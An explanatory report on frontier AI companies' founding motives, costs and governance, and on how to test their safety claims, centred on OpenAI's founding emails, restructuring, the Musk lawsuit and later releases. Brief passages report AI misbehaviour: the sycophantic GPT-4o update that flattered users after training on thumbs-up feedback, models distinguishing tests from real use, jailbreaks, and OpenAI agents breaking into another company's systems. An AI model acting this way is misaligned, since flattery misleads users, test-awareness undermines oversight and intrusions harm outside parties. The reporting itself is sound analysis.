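# Why new frontier AI companies are founded, and how their stated safety concerns relate to what they release

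## Frontier AI companies and how to check their motives and safety promises

A frontier AI company trains AI models at or near the highest general capability of their time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are the best-known examples. Several of their founders have warned that the technology could cause enormous harm, including human extinction, yet they still build it. They usually argue that somebody will build powerful AI anyway, so cautious people should be among those who lead. Critics suspect that the warnings are advertising, or that the founders believe them but carry on for money and power. Emails, court records and product decisions provide evidence of the founders' motives.

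*Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, uses "frontier AI" to mean the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time. GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but no longer is. A *lab* is a company or nonprofit that trains its own frontier or near-frontier models, which excludes firms that build apps on models they rent from others.

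### What it costs to compete

Training a model means running vast amounts of text, code and images through it while adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. This takes a huge quantity of specialised chips, and the lab needs more of them afterwards to run the model for customers. The industry calls this computing power "compute". Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that Google DeepMind alone had the equivalent of between 1 million and 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips in late 2025.

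Frontier AI companies' spending has grown very fast. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) cites people familiar with OpenAI's finances who say the company is on track to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027.

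People often quote the price of one training run instead, which is much lower. In November 2025 Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* put it at hundreds of millions of dollars, soon to approach $1 billion. But a company does a lot of other research before the run that produces the finished model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and that only 9.6% of it went to final runs for models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models it never released. At two much smaller Chinese labs, final runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million in research compute and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million.

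Those last two totals matter for who can enter the field. A lab that follows the leaders can learn from them which ideas work and skip some of the searching, so it can get fairly close for a small fraction of the money. Denain and Wu think MiniMax's figures fit this explanation and Z.ai's don't, but with only three companies they draw no firm conclusion. Companies that want to lead have to commit money early. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reported that an amended version of Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, showed $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing. Of that, $70.7 billion falls due within a year, and some of the contracts require payment even if the capacity sits idle. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that a company that buys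 too little computing loses customers to competitors, while one that buys too much may not earn enough to cover the bill. Buying too little in advance can also be expensive. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, after buying $5 billion of compute at short notice.

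A newcomer must also buy from its competitors. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent compute to Anthropic, own stakes in it, use its models and sell rival AI products. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that these suppliers could put their own needs first.

A reputation for caution also helps AI companies hire researchers. In an earlier study of models such as GPT-4, Epoch AI estimated that research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the development cost. The few people who know how to train a frontier model can choose their employer, and some choose based on safety. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, Anthropic told investors that morale could fall and people could leave if employees who joined for its safety mission came to feel that the company was not living up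 to it.

Even founders who don't care about money face financial pressure, because staying at the frontier requires earning or raising tens of billions of dollars, and the people who supply it will want something in return.

### Motives, and why they are hard to separate

Five motives recur in the founding of AI labs. The most obvious is profit. Another is rivalry. Some founders want to beat a competitor, or to prevent any single company or country from being the only one with the most powerful AI. Some have a belief about how AI should be built, such as that developers should publish their models for anyone to use, or that the whole industry is pursuing the wrong line of research. Others want personal control or the status of running an important lab. And some fear harm from accidents, misuse or AI that escapes human control, and think they would handle the danger better than the people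 now in charge.

A single decision can serve several motives at once. A researcher who quits a large lab to found a competitor may sincerely think the old employer is reckless, and will also get a bigger stake and the final say. Fear of harm and desire for control are especially hard to separate, because people who say AI is safe only when careful people control it tend to consider themselves careful.

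Companies also adopt safety measures from mixed motives, and how mixed they are depends on the customer. CNAS expects governments and businesses to be fairly risk-averse buyers. Consumers often cannot judge a product's risks, and some of the harm falls on people who never bought it. If that is right, a lab that sells to banks gets paid for making its model cautious, so its caution reveals little about its founders' motives. The same caution in a companionship app for teenagers may drive users away, so it is better evidence of concern about safety. One can test how much a motive mattered by asking whether the company would have made the same decision without it.

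### Corporate forms

Some founders wrote their stated purpose into their company's legal structure. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, explain that in an ordinary startup, venture capital investors typically buy preferred shares, which carry special privileges, and take seats on the board. Through the board, they can replace senior managers and influence large decisions, including whether to sell the company. A founder who worries that investors will push for a risky launch has a reason to choose a different legal structure.

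A *nonprofit* has no owners. It may earn money but cannot pay out profits to anyone, and its board must pursue its stated mission. It also has no shares to sell, which makes it much harder to raise enough money to cover the prices above.

OpenAI devised the *capped-profit company* in 2019 as a compromise. The term describes how a company is set up and is not a separate legal category. Investors can earn up to a fixed multiple of what they put in, and anything beyond that goes to a controlling nonprofit. With a cap of ten times, an investor who put in $10 million could take out at most $100 million. A higher cap restrains investors and the company less.

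Anthropic is a *public benefit corporation*, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Its purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term benefit. Under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, directors must balance this purpose with shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The law allows directors to give up profit for safety but does little to require it, because it does not fix how much weight each interest gets, and only shareholders, not the other people affected, can sue over the balance.

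### Four kinds of evidence

Public statements are the weakest evidence of a motive, because people shape them for an audience. Anthropic's prospectus, for example, promises an "age of miracles" and warns of "existential risks to society", as Nolan noted. Yet the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who read it closely, thought the company was trying to "sound as much as possible like a normal company" by playing down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). The same founders have reason to sound graver when they talk to legislators or recruits. A prospectus also lists risks partly to defend against lawsuits, so even an alarming sentence in one may reflect legal caution more than the founders' views.

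Sworn testimony is better evidence, because witnesses who lie risk prosecution and the other side's lawyers can question them. But witnesses usually testify years later, with money or reputation at stake, and people tend to remember their own actions favorably.

Private records made at the time, such as emails, messages, diaries and board minutes, rank even higher than testimony, since the writers did not yet know how things would turn out or what they would need to defend. But founders also write privately to persuade each other and to win over donors and star researchers. When the records come out through a lawsuit, each side picks the passages that help it. Ranking these records above testimony is a judgement call, and on some points testimony is the only evidence.

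Conduct ranks first, because the people who act bear the consequences. But the same launch or delay can fit three motives, so interpreting it still requires the other kinds of evidence.

### Where a safety concern can change a product

A *guardrail* is any measure that limits what a model will do or who may use it. A lab can add one at almost any stage. It can remove dangerous material, such as text on growing pathogens, from the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, or add filters to the finished model that block dangerous questions and answers. Each of these can make the model less useful. For example, a filter that stops would-be poisoners will also hinder toxicologists.

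Before launch, the lab can test the model for dangerous abilities and move the launch date if the results are bad. It can also choose a *restricted release*, giving the model only to selected users or giving the public a version with extra limits. After launch, it can forbid certain uses and cut off customers who break the rules. Cutting off customers means losing measurable revenue. Nolan reported that Anthropic estimated 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be violating its policies.

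CNAS points out that companies have mostly made these choices at their own discretion. Users also find prompts that get around guardrails (jailbreaking), and when a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone with enough skill can remove the guardrails.

Labs publish two kinds of document that record what they intend and what they did. A *safety framework* is a developer's policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. It usually names capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger protections. It may also include a pause commitment, which is a promise to stop training or releasing models until those protections exist. A *system card* is published with a particular model and reports its tests, risks and protections. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners in April 2026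 because of its hacking ability, was 244 pages long, according to *The Deferral Trap*. A lab writes both documents about its own products, so they count as public statements until someone compares them with what the lab does.

Some evidence suggests that testing changes releases. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. It also warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes a test that finds no problems less reassuring.

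Publishing a safety framework, however, is weaker evidence than it used to be. A framework set a lab apart in 2023, but twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, by Bengio and colleagues' count. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), a paper on how developers show good intentions, lists what can go wrong with such signals: how easily someone can send one without doing what it stands for, how its meaning depends on context, and how bad incentives change that meaning.

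### The costly-decision test

Checking a company's safety claim means asking what its people said, what they decided, what the company gave up as a result, and what else could explain the decision. A decision to give up revenue, users, time or capability for safety is stronger evidence of a company's priorities than a statement is.

The study of international relations has a similar idea, called costly signals. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, defines these as statements or actions that leave the sender worse off if it backs down. Its researchers distinguish four mechanisms, the first of which is tying the sender's hands through a public commitment. The sender bears sunk costs from the start, as with a large testing facility, and instalment costs later, as with continuing verification. It bears reducible costs up front but can earn them back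 over time, and CSET's examples include investment in models that are easier to interpret.

These mechanisms provide quite different evidence about AI labs. A lab gives up almost nothing by announcing that it will pause if a model crosses a set threshold. Its behavior is more informative when a model has crossed that threshold and a competitor is about to launch. A lab may recoup its spending on interpretable models from business customers who value them, so that spending could be an ordinary investment.

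Failing the test doesn't prove that a founder's fear is fake. A founder may sincerely believe that falling behind would leave the frontier to someone less careful, and so refuse every safety measure that would put the company at a disadvantage. Failing does show that the fear isn't changing the product, which is what affects the public.

The last two questions take the most work to answer, as an invented example shows. A lab called Halden finishes a model in March and announces that the model is too good at hacking for general release. For three months, only forty partner companies may use it, and together they pay $15 million a month. Halden could earn $100 million a month by selling to the public if it had enough chips. On those numbers, Halden earns $45 million over the three months instead of $300 million, so the delay looks like caution because it costs the lab $255 million.

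Now suppose Halden has chips for only a fifth of that demand until a new data centre opens in June. It could have sold at most $60 million over the three months, so the net cost of the delay falls to $15 million. Such a shortage is realistic. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that the industry was not buying enough compute to meet full demand, even at record levels of spending. If Halden is also raising money in April, headlines about a model too powerful to release may be worth more than $15 million. The delay would then have no net cost, and marketing would explain it as well as any other motive.

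More evidence could separate the explanations. Caution would be more likely if February emails showed testers reporting an alarming result and managers then moving the release date, or if the public version had new guardrails. If the same model goes on sale unchanged in the week the data centre opens, the chip shortage is the better explanation. Investor slides that lead with the danger would suggest marketing. All three may be true, since managers with no chips to spare lose little by listening to their testers. It would be a harder test of Halden if the testers asked for another month once the company had plenty of chips.

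## Why OpenAI was founded and why it turned to profit

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit whose founders promised research free of any need to make money. By May 2026 it was a company worth $852 billion, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The public knows an unusual amount about how this happened, because one founder, Elon Musk, sued the others in 2024. Years of private emails and text messages became public through the case, along with a journal, and Musk and two of his co-founders testified in court in 2026.

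### The worry about Google

On May 25, 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the startup accelerator Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. Altman thought it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. In that case, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google seemed likely to, partly because it had bought DeepMind, a leading London AI lab, the year before. Altman suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology on the world's behalf and the staff would get startup-like pay if the project worked.

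A month later Altman sent Musk a fuller plan. The lab would build the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", which he thought was the safest version of the future. Safety would be "a first-class requirement". He proposed a governing group of five: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. They would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world when the answer wasn't obvious. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

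The safety concerns behind OpenAI's founding were mostly about who would hold the power. Altman thought AI would be safer in many hands than in one company's, although his plan had five rich men decide the hard cases. In November he also proposed that the bylaws require the board's consent before the lab released any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. He was in less of a hurry for outside rules, and planned to hold back a public letter on AI regulation until the lab was running.

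Musk's fear centered on DeepMind and its chief executive, Demis Hassabis. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be really bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In September 2017, two co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote in an email to Musk that he feared Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", and that they feared it too. OpenAI defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

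The 2016 email was part of a discussion about salaries. Brockman had asked how much to offer new researchers, and Musk told him to go higher, or "we will get whipped by Deepmind". Musk was frightened of DeepMind and wanted to beat it, and the two motives are hard to separate.

### The launch statement

In its public announcement of December 11, 2015, OpenAI (2015) promised to work for everyone's good, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and warned that human-level AI could do great damage "if built or used incorrectly". The announcement did not mention OpenAI's rivals, Google and DeepMind.

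The copy of the statement now on OpenAI's website says the founders wanted AI to be as widely distributed "as possible", but the launch-day text reproduced in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) had "as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the launch-day wording a day later. The change could be an editing slip, and the warning about damage is still there, but the 2015 text is the better source for what the founders promised.

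The founders also wrote the statement to recruit staff. Three days before the launch, Musk told Altman, "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent." In November he had told Brockman that $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending, so they should announce $1 billion, and he would cover whatever nobody else gave. According to company figures reported by Fortune (2024), Musk gave the nonprofit less than $45 million and all other donors together gave more than $90 million. The statement had disclosed that OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the $1 billion in the next few years. Still, by November 2017, according to Brockman's notes of a meeting, Musk was complaining that people named on the website hadn't contributed.

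The promise of openness had a similar double purpose. OpenAI publicly said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish. Three weeks later, Sutskever wrote to the other founders that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI, and Musk replied "Yup". Sutskever's reason was that publishing everything could help someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware build an unsafe system. He thought it was "totally OK to not share the science", but that sharing everything was the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes".

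Sutskever wanted OpenAI to be open at first because it helped with hiring, and to share less later for safety. The founders were partly open about the plan to share less. In March 2016 Brockman drafted an answer for a *Wired* fact checker saying that it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately, and Musk approved it. The exchange is awkward for Musk, who later argued in court that he had given his money on condition that OpenAI stay open source.

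### The 2017 talks

By the summer of 2017 the founders doubted that donations would be enough. Sutskever argued in a July 12 email that breakthroughs in AI had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train. If an experiment takes longer than that, he wrote, researchers can't keep it all in their heads and improve on it. A lab with slow computers therefore can't find the ideas that a lab with fast ones can, and fast computers require a lot of capital. The next day Brockman told Shivon Zilis, a Musk employee who was his link to OpenAI, that Musk thought the nonprofit had been right early on but might not be right now. Brockman and Sutskever agreed.

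Musk had suggested a standard corporation with a parallel nonprofit in November 2015, before OpenAI existed. In a September 2017 call, he talked about turning OpenAI into something that was an "essentially philanthropic endeavor and is B-corp or C-corp". A C-corp is an ordinary company, and the founders used "B-corp" to mean a public benefit corporation. Musk's lawyers later quoted the philanthropic half of that remark in a court filing. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) printed the rest, including his comment that the nonprofit should still exist "in some form".

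The founders broadly agreed about the money but fell out over who would be in charge. According to Zilis's notes from late August, Brockman and Sutskever's one non-negotiable demand was an ironclad agreement that no single person would have absolute control of AGI. They could accept Musk having near-full control for two or three years if he put in the hours. Musk told Zilis that this was "very annoying" and that the two should go and start a company.

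In early September Brockman reported that Musk was fairly firm about owning between 50% and 60% of the shares. On September 13 Musk proposed a board on which he would appoint four directors and his three co-founders would hold three seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to sixteen people and his share of the votes fell to a quarter.

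As OpenAI's leaders remember it, Musk said he needed full control because he had been burned by not having it before. He also said that he deserved a majority of the shares and wanted to accumulate $80 billion for a self-sustaining city on Mars. When they discussed who would succeed him, he surprised the others by talking about his children controlling AGI. OpenAI published this account to rebut Musk three months before the trial, so it deserves less weight than the emails, which do confirm that he wanted control.

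On September 20 Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he didn't want that control, but he had also insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, even though he said he hated the job. They wrote that if the goal was to avoid a dictatorship, it was a bad idea to create a structure in which he could choose to become a dictator.

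They were almost as blunt with Altman, telling him they couldn't see why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, since his stated reasons kept changing. They asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They also criticized themselves for letting the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions, and for keeping quiet about control because they thought their shares were good enough.

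Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough. He said they could either leave and do something on their own or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit. He would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to stay. Altman wrote the next morning that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!"

### Brockman's journal

Brockman's private notes from the same weeks are less high-minded than the email. A January 2026 ruling, reproduced as FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, quotes a September 2017 entry in which he called this the only chance to get out from under Musk and then asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He wrote that accepting Musk's terms would destroy both "our ability to choose" and "the economics". He cared about both. The economic motive was also acknowledged in the email to Musk, but without a figure.

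Brockman's entries from November 6 caused more trouble. Musk wanted a commitment to the nonprofit. By OpenAI's account, he asked for two more board seats for himself, a promise from Brockman and Sutskever not to quit for some time, and an agreement not to hire away staff. After a breakfast with Sutskever, Brockman wrote that they both truly wanted the b-corp. He added that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they switched to a b-corp three months later "then it was a lie".

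Musk's side presented that line as evidence of planned deceit. OpenAI's longer extract makes it look better, because Brockman went on to work out what they could truthfully say, which was that they had concerns and wanted to see how fundraising went. He was trying not to lie, since he decided against making a promise that might turn out false. OpenAI adds that Brockman and Sutskever never accepted Musk's terms, and that Musk and his staff knew which structure the two preferred.

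Brockman expected that if they turned OpenAI into a for-profit, Musk could correctly say they "weren't honest with him in the end" about still wanting a for-profit without him. He also wrote that taking the nonprofit from Musk and converting it without him would be "pretty morally bankrupt". Days later, under the heading "our plan", he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions".

Brockman testified at the trial that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion (Bloomberg Law, *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion*, 2026). Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, read him the $1 billion entry and asked why he hadn't given most of the money to the nonprofit. According to Local News Matters, Molo also pressed him to admit that building such a fortune was far outside OpenAI's mission. The defence argued, according to The Next Web's summary, that Musk's team had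 cherry-picked a few lines from hundreds of pages of reflective writing full of self-doubt and aspiration.

Brockman wrote the $1 billion line in his journal while he was deciding which structure to accept, so money was at least one of the things he was weighing. Still, people write things in journals that they never act on, and his fortune in 2026 doesn't prove that he was greedy in 2017.

### Musk leaves

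The founders spent the winter looking for money. One idea was to raise $10 billion through an initial coin offering, the sale of a new digital currency. According to OpenAI, Musk agreed to this in mid-January 2018. Altman then reported that members of the safety team had a lot of concerns about it, and by the end of the month Musk had rejected it because he thought it would destroy OpenAI's credibility.

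On January 31, 2018, Musk wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Andrej Karpathy, a founding member who had moved to Tesla, suggested that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla "as its cash cow". Musk forwarded the suggestion to Brockman and Sutskever with his approval. The merger might have solved the money problem, and it would have put OpenAI inside a company Musk ran. The others refused. Musk resigned from the board on February 20. That December he wrote that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". He kept paying for OpenAI's office space until September 2020 and later founded a competitor, xAI.

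### The capped-profit company and Microsoft

In March 2019 OpenAI created OpenAI LP, a capped-profit company. In a draft announcement he sent to Musk, Altman wrote that OpenAI would need many billions of dollars and had not been able to raise that much as a nonprofit. The new company capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, up from the 50 times Altman had been discussing a year earlier.

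The structure did include protections for the mission. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Altman later told Musk that the board could cancel all the equity if safety required it, which is an unusual condition to ask investors to accept.

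It is unclear how much the cap restrained anyone. According to FindLaw, OpenAI testified that the cap was "north of $250 billion", and the nonprofit would receive only the returns left over after that. OpenAI also moved all its employees and substantially all its intellectual property out of the nonprofit. Altman told Musk that investors "should never expect a profit", but the judge found no evidence that he gave Musk the details of the cap or told him about the transfer.

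Microsoft supplied most of the early money, with a separate limit on what it could take out for each investment:

| Date | Microsoft's investment | Most it could take out |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising 20% a year from January 2025 |

The cap multiple fell from 20 to 6, consistent with OpenAI's promise of lower caps for later investors. But a cap that rises by 20% a year doubles in about four years, so it becomes steadily less likely to limit returns. Microsoft invested another $750 million in late 2024.

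Microsoft's 2019 investment also came with conditions. Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier and got the sole right to commercialize one model for a year, during which OpenAI could not make that model open source. In March 2018, when Altman first described a commercial venture, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had written to colleagues, "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans?" He couldn't imagine that they had funded an open effort so that it could build "a closed, for profit thing on its back".

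### The restructuring and who owns OpenAI now

By February 2022 Altman was telling Microsoft that nonprofit control was awkward for an increasingly commercial company. He proposed a restructuring intended partly to remove the nonprofit from formal control. The stated reason was "private benefit risk", the danger of breaking the rule that a charity may not operate for private gain.

In April 2025 twelve former employees, mostly from safety and policy roles, filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, arguing that the nonprofit should keep control of the company. One of them, Todor Markov, told Fortune (2025) that a large part of his life savings was in OpenAI shares, so he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won. OpenAI answered that it was adopting the same structure as Anthropic, where some of the twelve now worked. Working for a competitor is a reason for some suspicion, but Markov's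 objection is more credible than most because it went against his own financial interest.

OpenAI completed the conversion in October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, still controlled by the nonprofit, which is now called the OpenAI Foundation. Ordinary shares replaced capped returns, so the foundation now holds shares as other investors do and has given up its claim to all returns above the cap. OpenAI valued the foundation's shares at about $130 billion in January 2026.

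Microsoft signed a nonbinding agreement in September 2025 that would let it convert its investments into OpenAI shares. Brockman holds a stake worth almost $30 billion. Altman told Musk in 2022 that he had never had equity. Musk has no stake. According to Altman, OpenAI offered Musk equity in the capped-profit company and Musk turned it down.

OpenAI also changed the wording of its mission. Willison (2026) tracked the formal versions in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* and found that a 2024 revision removed the mention of safety and replaced several sentences with one about ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity".

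### The trial and the verdict

Musk argued that OpenAI had used his charitable donations of about $38 million to build a business. He asked for up to $134 billion in damages, removal of Altman and Brockman, and reversal of the conversion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*.

In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the conversion while the lawsuit went on. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reports that she called it "a toss-up" whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, and saw evidence that he had considered converting OpenAI himself. In January 2026 she let the case go to trial, writing that Brockman's notes "could be read to suggest" an intent to deceive. At that stage the law required her to read the evidence in the way most favorable to Musk, so she did not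 find that Brockman had deceived anyone.

On May 18, 2026, after a three-week trial and two hours of deliberation, nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jury was advisory, so the judge could have decided otherwise, but she adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims, including those against Microsoft. The jurors answered only questions about the time limit, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026). Neither they nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had broken a promise to Musk or betrayed its mission.

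The time limit for suing depends on when a plaintiff discovered the harm or should have discovered it. California allows three years for fraud, for example, and Musk sued in August 2024. OpenAI pointed out that Altman had sent Musk terms for the new company in August 2018 and the draft announcement in March 2019. In September 2020, Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". Musk answered that OpenAI had changed gradually and that he did not understand how far it had gone until 2023.

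Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, arguing that nobody had ruled on the merits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. OpenAI writes on its page about the dispute that the court has affirmed the verdict, and does not mention an appeal there.

### Safety as a purpose and as a recruiting pitch

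Without a ruling, we can judge the founders' motives only from the records. OpenAI's defenders think it sought money in order to pursue safety. A more cynical reading is that the mission helped the founders recruit people and justify their own control.

Altman's first emails to Musk support the defenders, because he wrote them in private and before there was a company to protect. However, Musk was very rich and known to fear AI, and Altman wanted his help. The "Honest Thoughts" email is better evidence. In it, Sutskever and Brockman admitted that they had been afraid to speak up, then told Musk, their largest donor, something he did not want to hear. He cut off his regular donations. They were defending the principle that nobody should have sole control of AGI, and it cost them funding, but they were also protecting their own say in the company and, as Brockman's journal shows, their financial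 interests.

Many early employees also gave up higher pay. Brockman told Musk in February 2016 that Facebook had verbally offered Wojciech Zaremba, one of the founding researchers, about $1.25 million a year. OpenAI was paying its founding team $275,000 plus some Y Combinator stock. This supports both readings, because researchers took less money out of belief in the mission, and that made the mission very useful to a lab that couldn't match its competitors' offers. In January 2018, Brockman called the moral high ground OpenAI's "biggest tool".

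OpenAI did need capital, and Musk, who later had the most reason to deny it, gave the highest estimate of how much. That need explains why OpenAI took investors, but not why Musk had to have a majority of the shares or why Brockman was thinking about his first billion.

All four founders seem to have sincerely feared a Google monopoly on AGI, since they kept returning to it in private. But they feared the wrong people having that power, so each could still believe that he should have it himself. Musk's records show this most clearly. In April 2016 he wrote that OpenAI existed so that no one company or person would control AI, but seventeen months later he was asking for control of OpenAI. Altman's motives are less clear. He took no shares, which makes it less likely that he was simply after money, but he wanted to be chief executive, and after nearly two years of working with him Sutskever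 and Brockman wrote that they still could not tell why.

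## OpenAI's safety promises and its product releases

The founders' emails do not show how much OpenAI's fear of dangerous AI would affect its decisions once it had something to sell. Several times since then, some people inside the company have had reasons to delay a launch that others wanted. In the early cases, OpenAI often launched anyway. But in August and September 2026, after its AI agents broke into another company's systems, OpenAI paused training and cancelled a model it had planned to launch within weeks.

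### GPT-2 and the case for releasing gradually

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write a page of passable English, and withheld the full version because people might use it to mass-produce spam and fake news. It published a small version at once, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This became known as staged release. OpenAI had no product to sell in 2019, so it gave up little by waiting. Some researchers accused it of seeking publicity.

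OpenAI later developed a broader argument for releasing models gradually, an approach it calls iterative deployment. It argues that if AI improves step by step, each model is practice for the next. Users find faults that testers miss, and do so while models are still too weak to do great damage. Schools, employers and legislators also get time to adjust, which they would not have if a lab worked in secret for years and then released something far more powerful.

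In March 2025 OpenAI published an account of its thinking that attributed its handling of the GPT-2 release to an earlier, more cautious outlook. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of "rewriting history". He thought the GPT-2 release had also been gradual, with OpenAI sharing lessons at each stage. He also objected that the new account biased OpenAI toward releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

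Brundage's complaint is about the burden of proof, and I think it is the right complaint to make. A company that wants revenue will release products early and often whether or not it prioritizes safety, so gradual release is little evidence of its priorities until someone has a reason to delay a release.

### Early launches and the computing pledge

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, as a free "research preview". The Atlantic later reported that OpenAI's leaders had heard Anthropic was building a chatbot. Helen Toner, a director at the time, said the board learned of the launch from Twitter. Users found faults quickly, which fits OpenAI's argument. But Google treated ChatGPT as an emergency within weeks, and Microsoft put an OpenAI model into its Bing search engine in February 2023. The release was supposed to give society time to adapt, but it reduced that time by speeding up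 other companies' releases.

OpenAI was more patient with GPT-4. It finished training the model in August 2022 and spent more than six months testing and adjusting it before launching it in March 2023. The delay is decent evidence of caution, because OpenAI was holding back a much better model than the one behind ChatGPT.

OpenAI released GPT-4o after a much shorter wait, on May 13, 2024, a day before Google's developer conference. That July, The Washington Post reported that members of the safety team had felt pressured to finish testing for catastrophic risks in one week, and that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. No catastrophe followed, so the test results may well have been right, but testers have very little power to delay a release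 when managers set the date before seeing the results.

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. It pledged the team 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, over four years. The pledge didn't include computing power secured later, so it was smaller than it sounded. If OpenAI's computing power tripled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be less than 1% of the total three years later.

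Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and never gave it close to the promised 20% of compute. Sutskever and Leike had both resigned that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Compute was OpenAI's scarcest resource, so its failure to provide the promised share shows that it put other work ahead of the team's safety research.

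### The update that flattered users

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of what went wrong.

The fault came from reinforcement learning, a late stage of training. The model writes answers to prompts, OpenAI scores the answers using several reward signals, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. One signal might measure whether an answer is correct, another whether it is safe, and another whether users like it. The weight OpenAI gives each signal shapes how the model behaves.

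The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also like answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and several other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone.

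Before the launch, the new version did well in OpenAI's automated tests and in an A/B test with a small number of users. Some expert testers, however, said that the model "felt" slightly off. They had not named sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI had no launch test for it, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. Managers launched the model despite the testers' concerns because the trial users liked it. OpenAI later admitted that this was "the wrong call".

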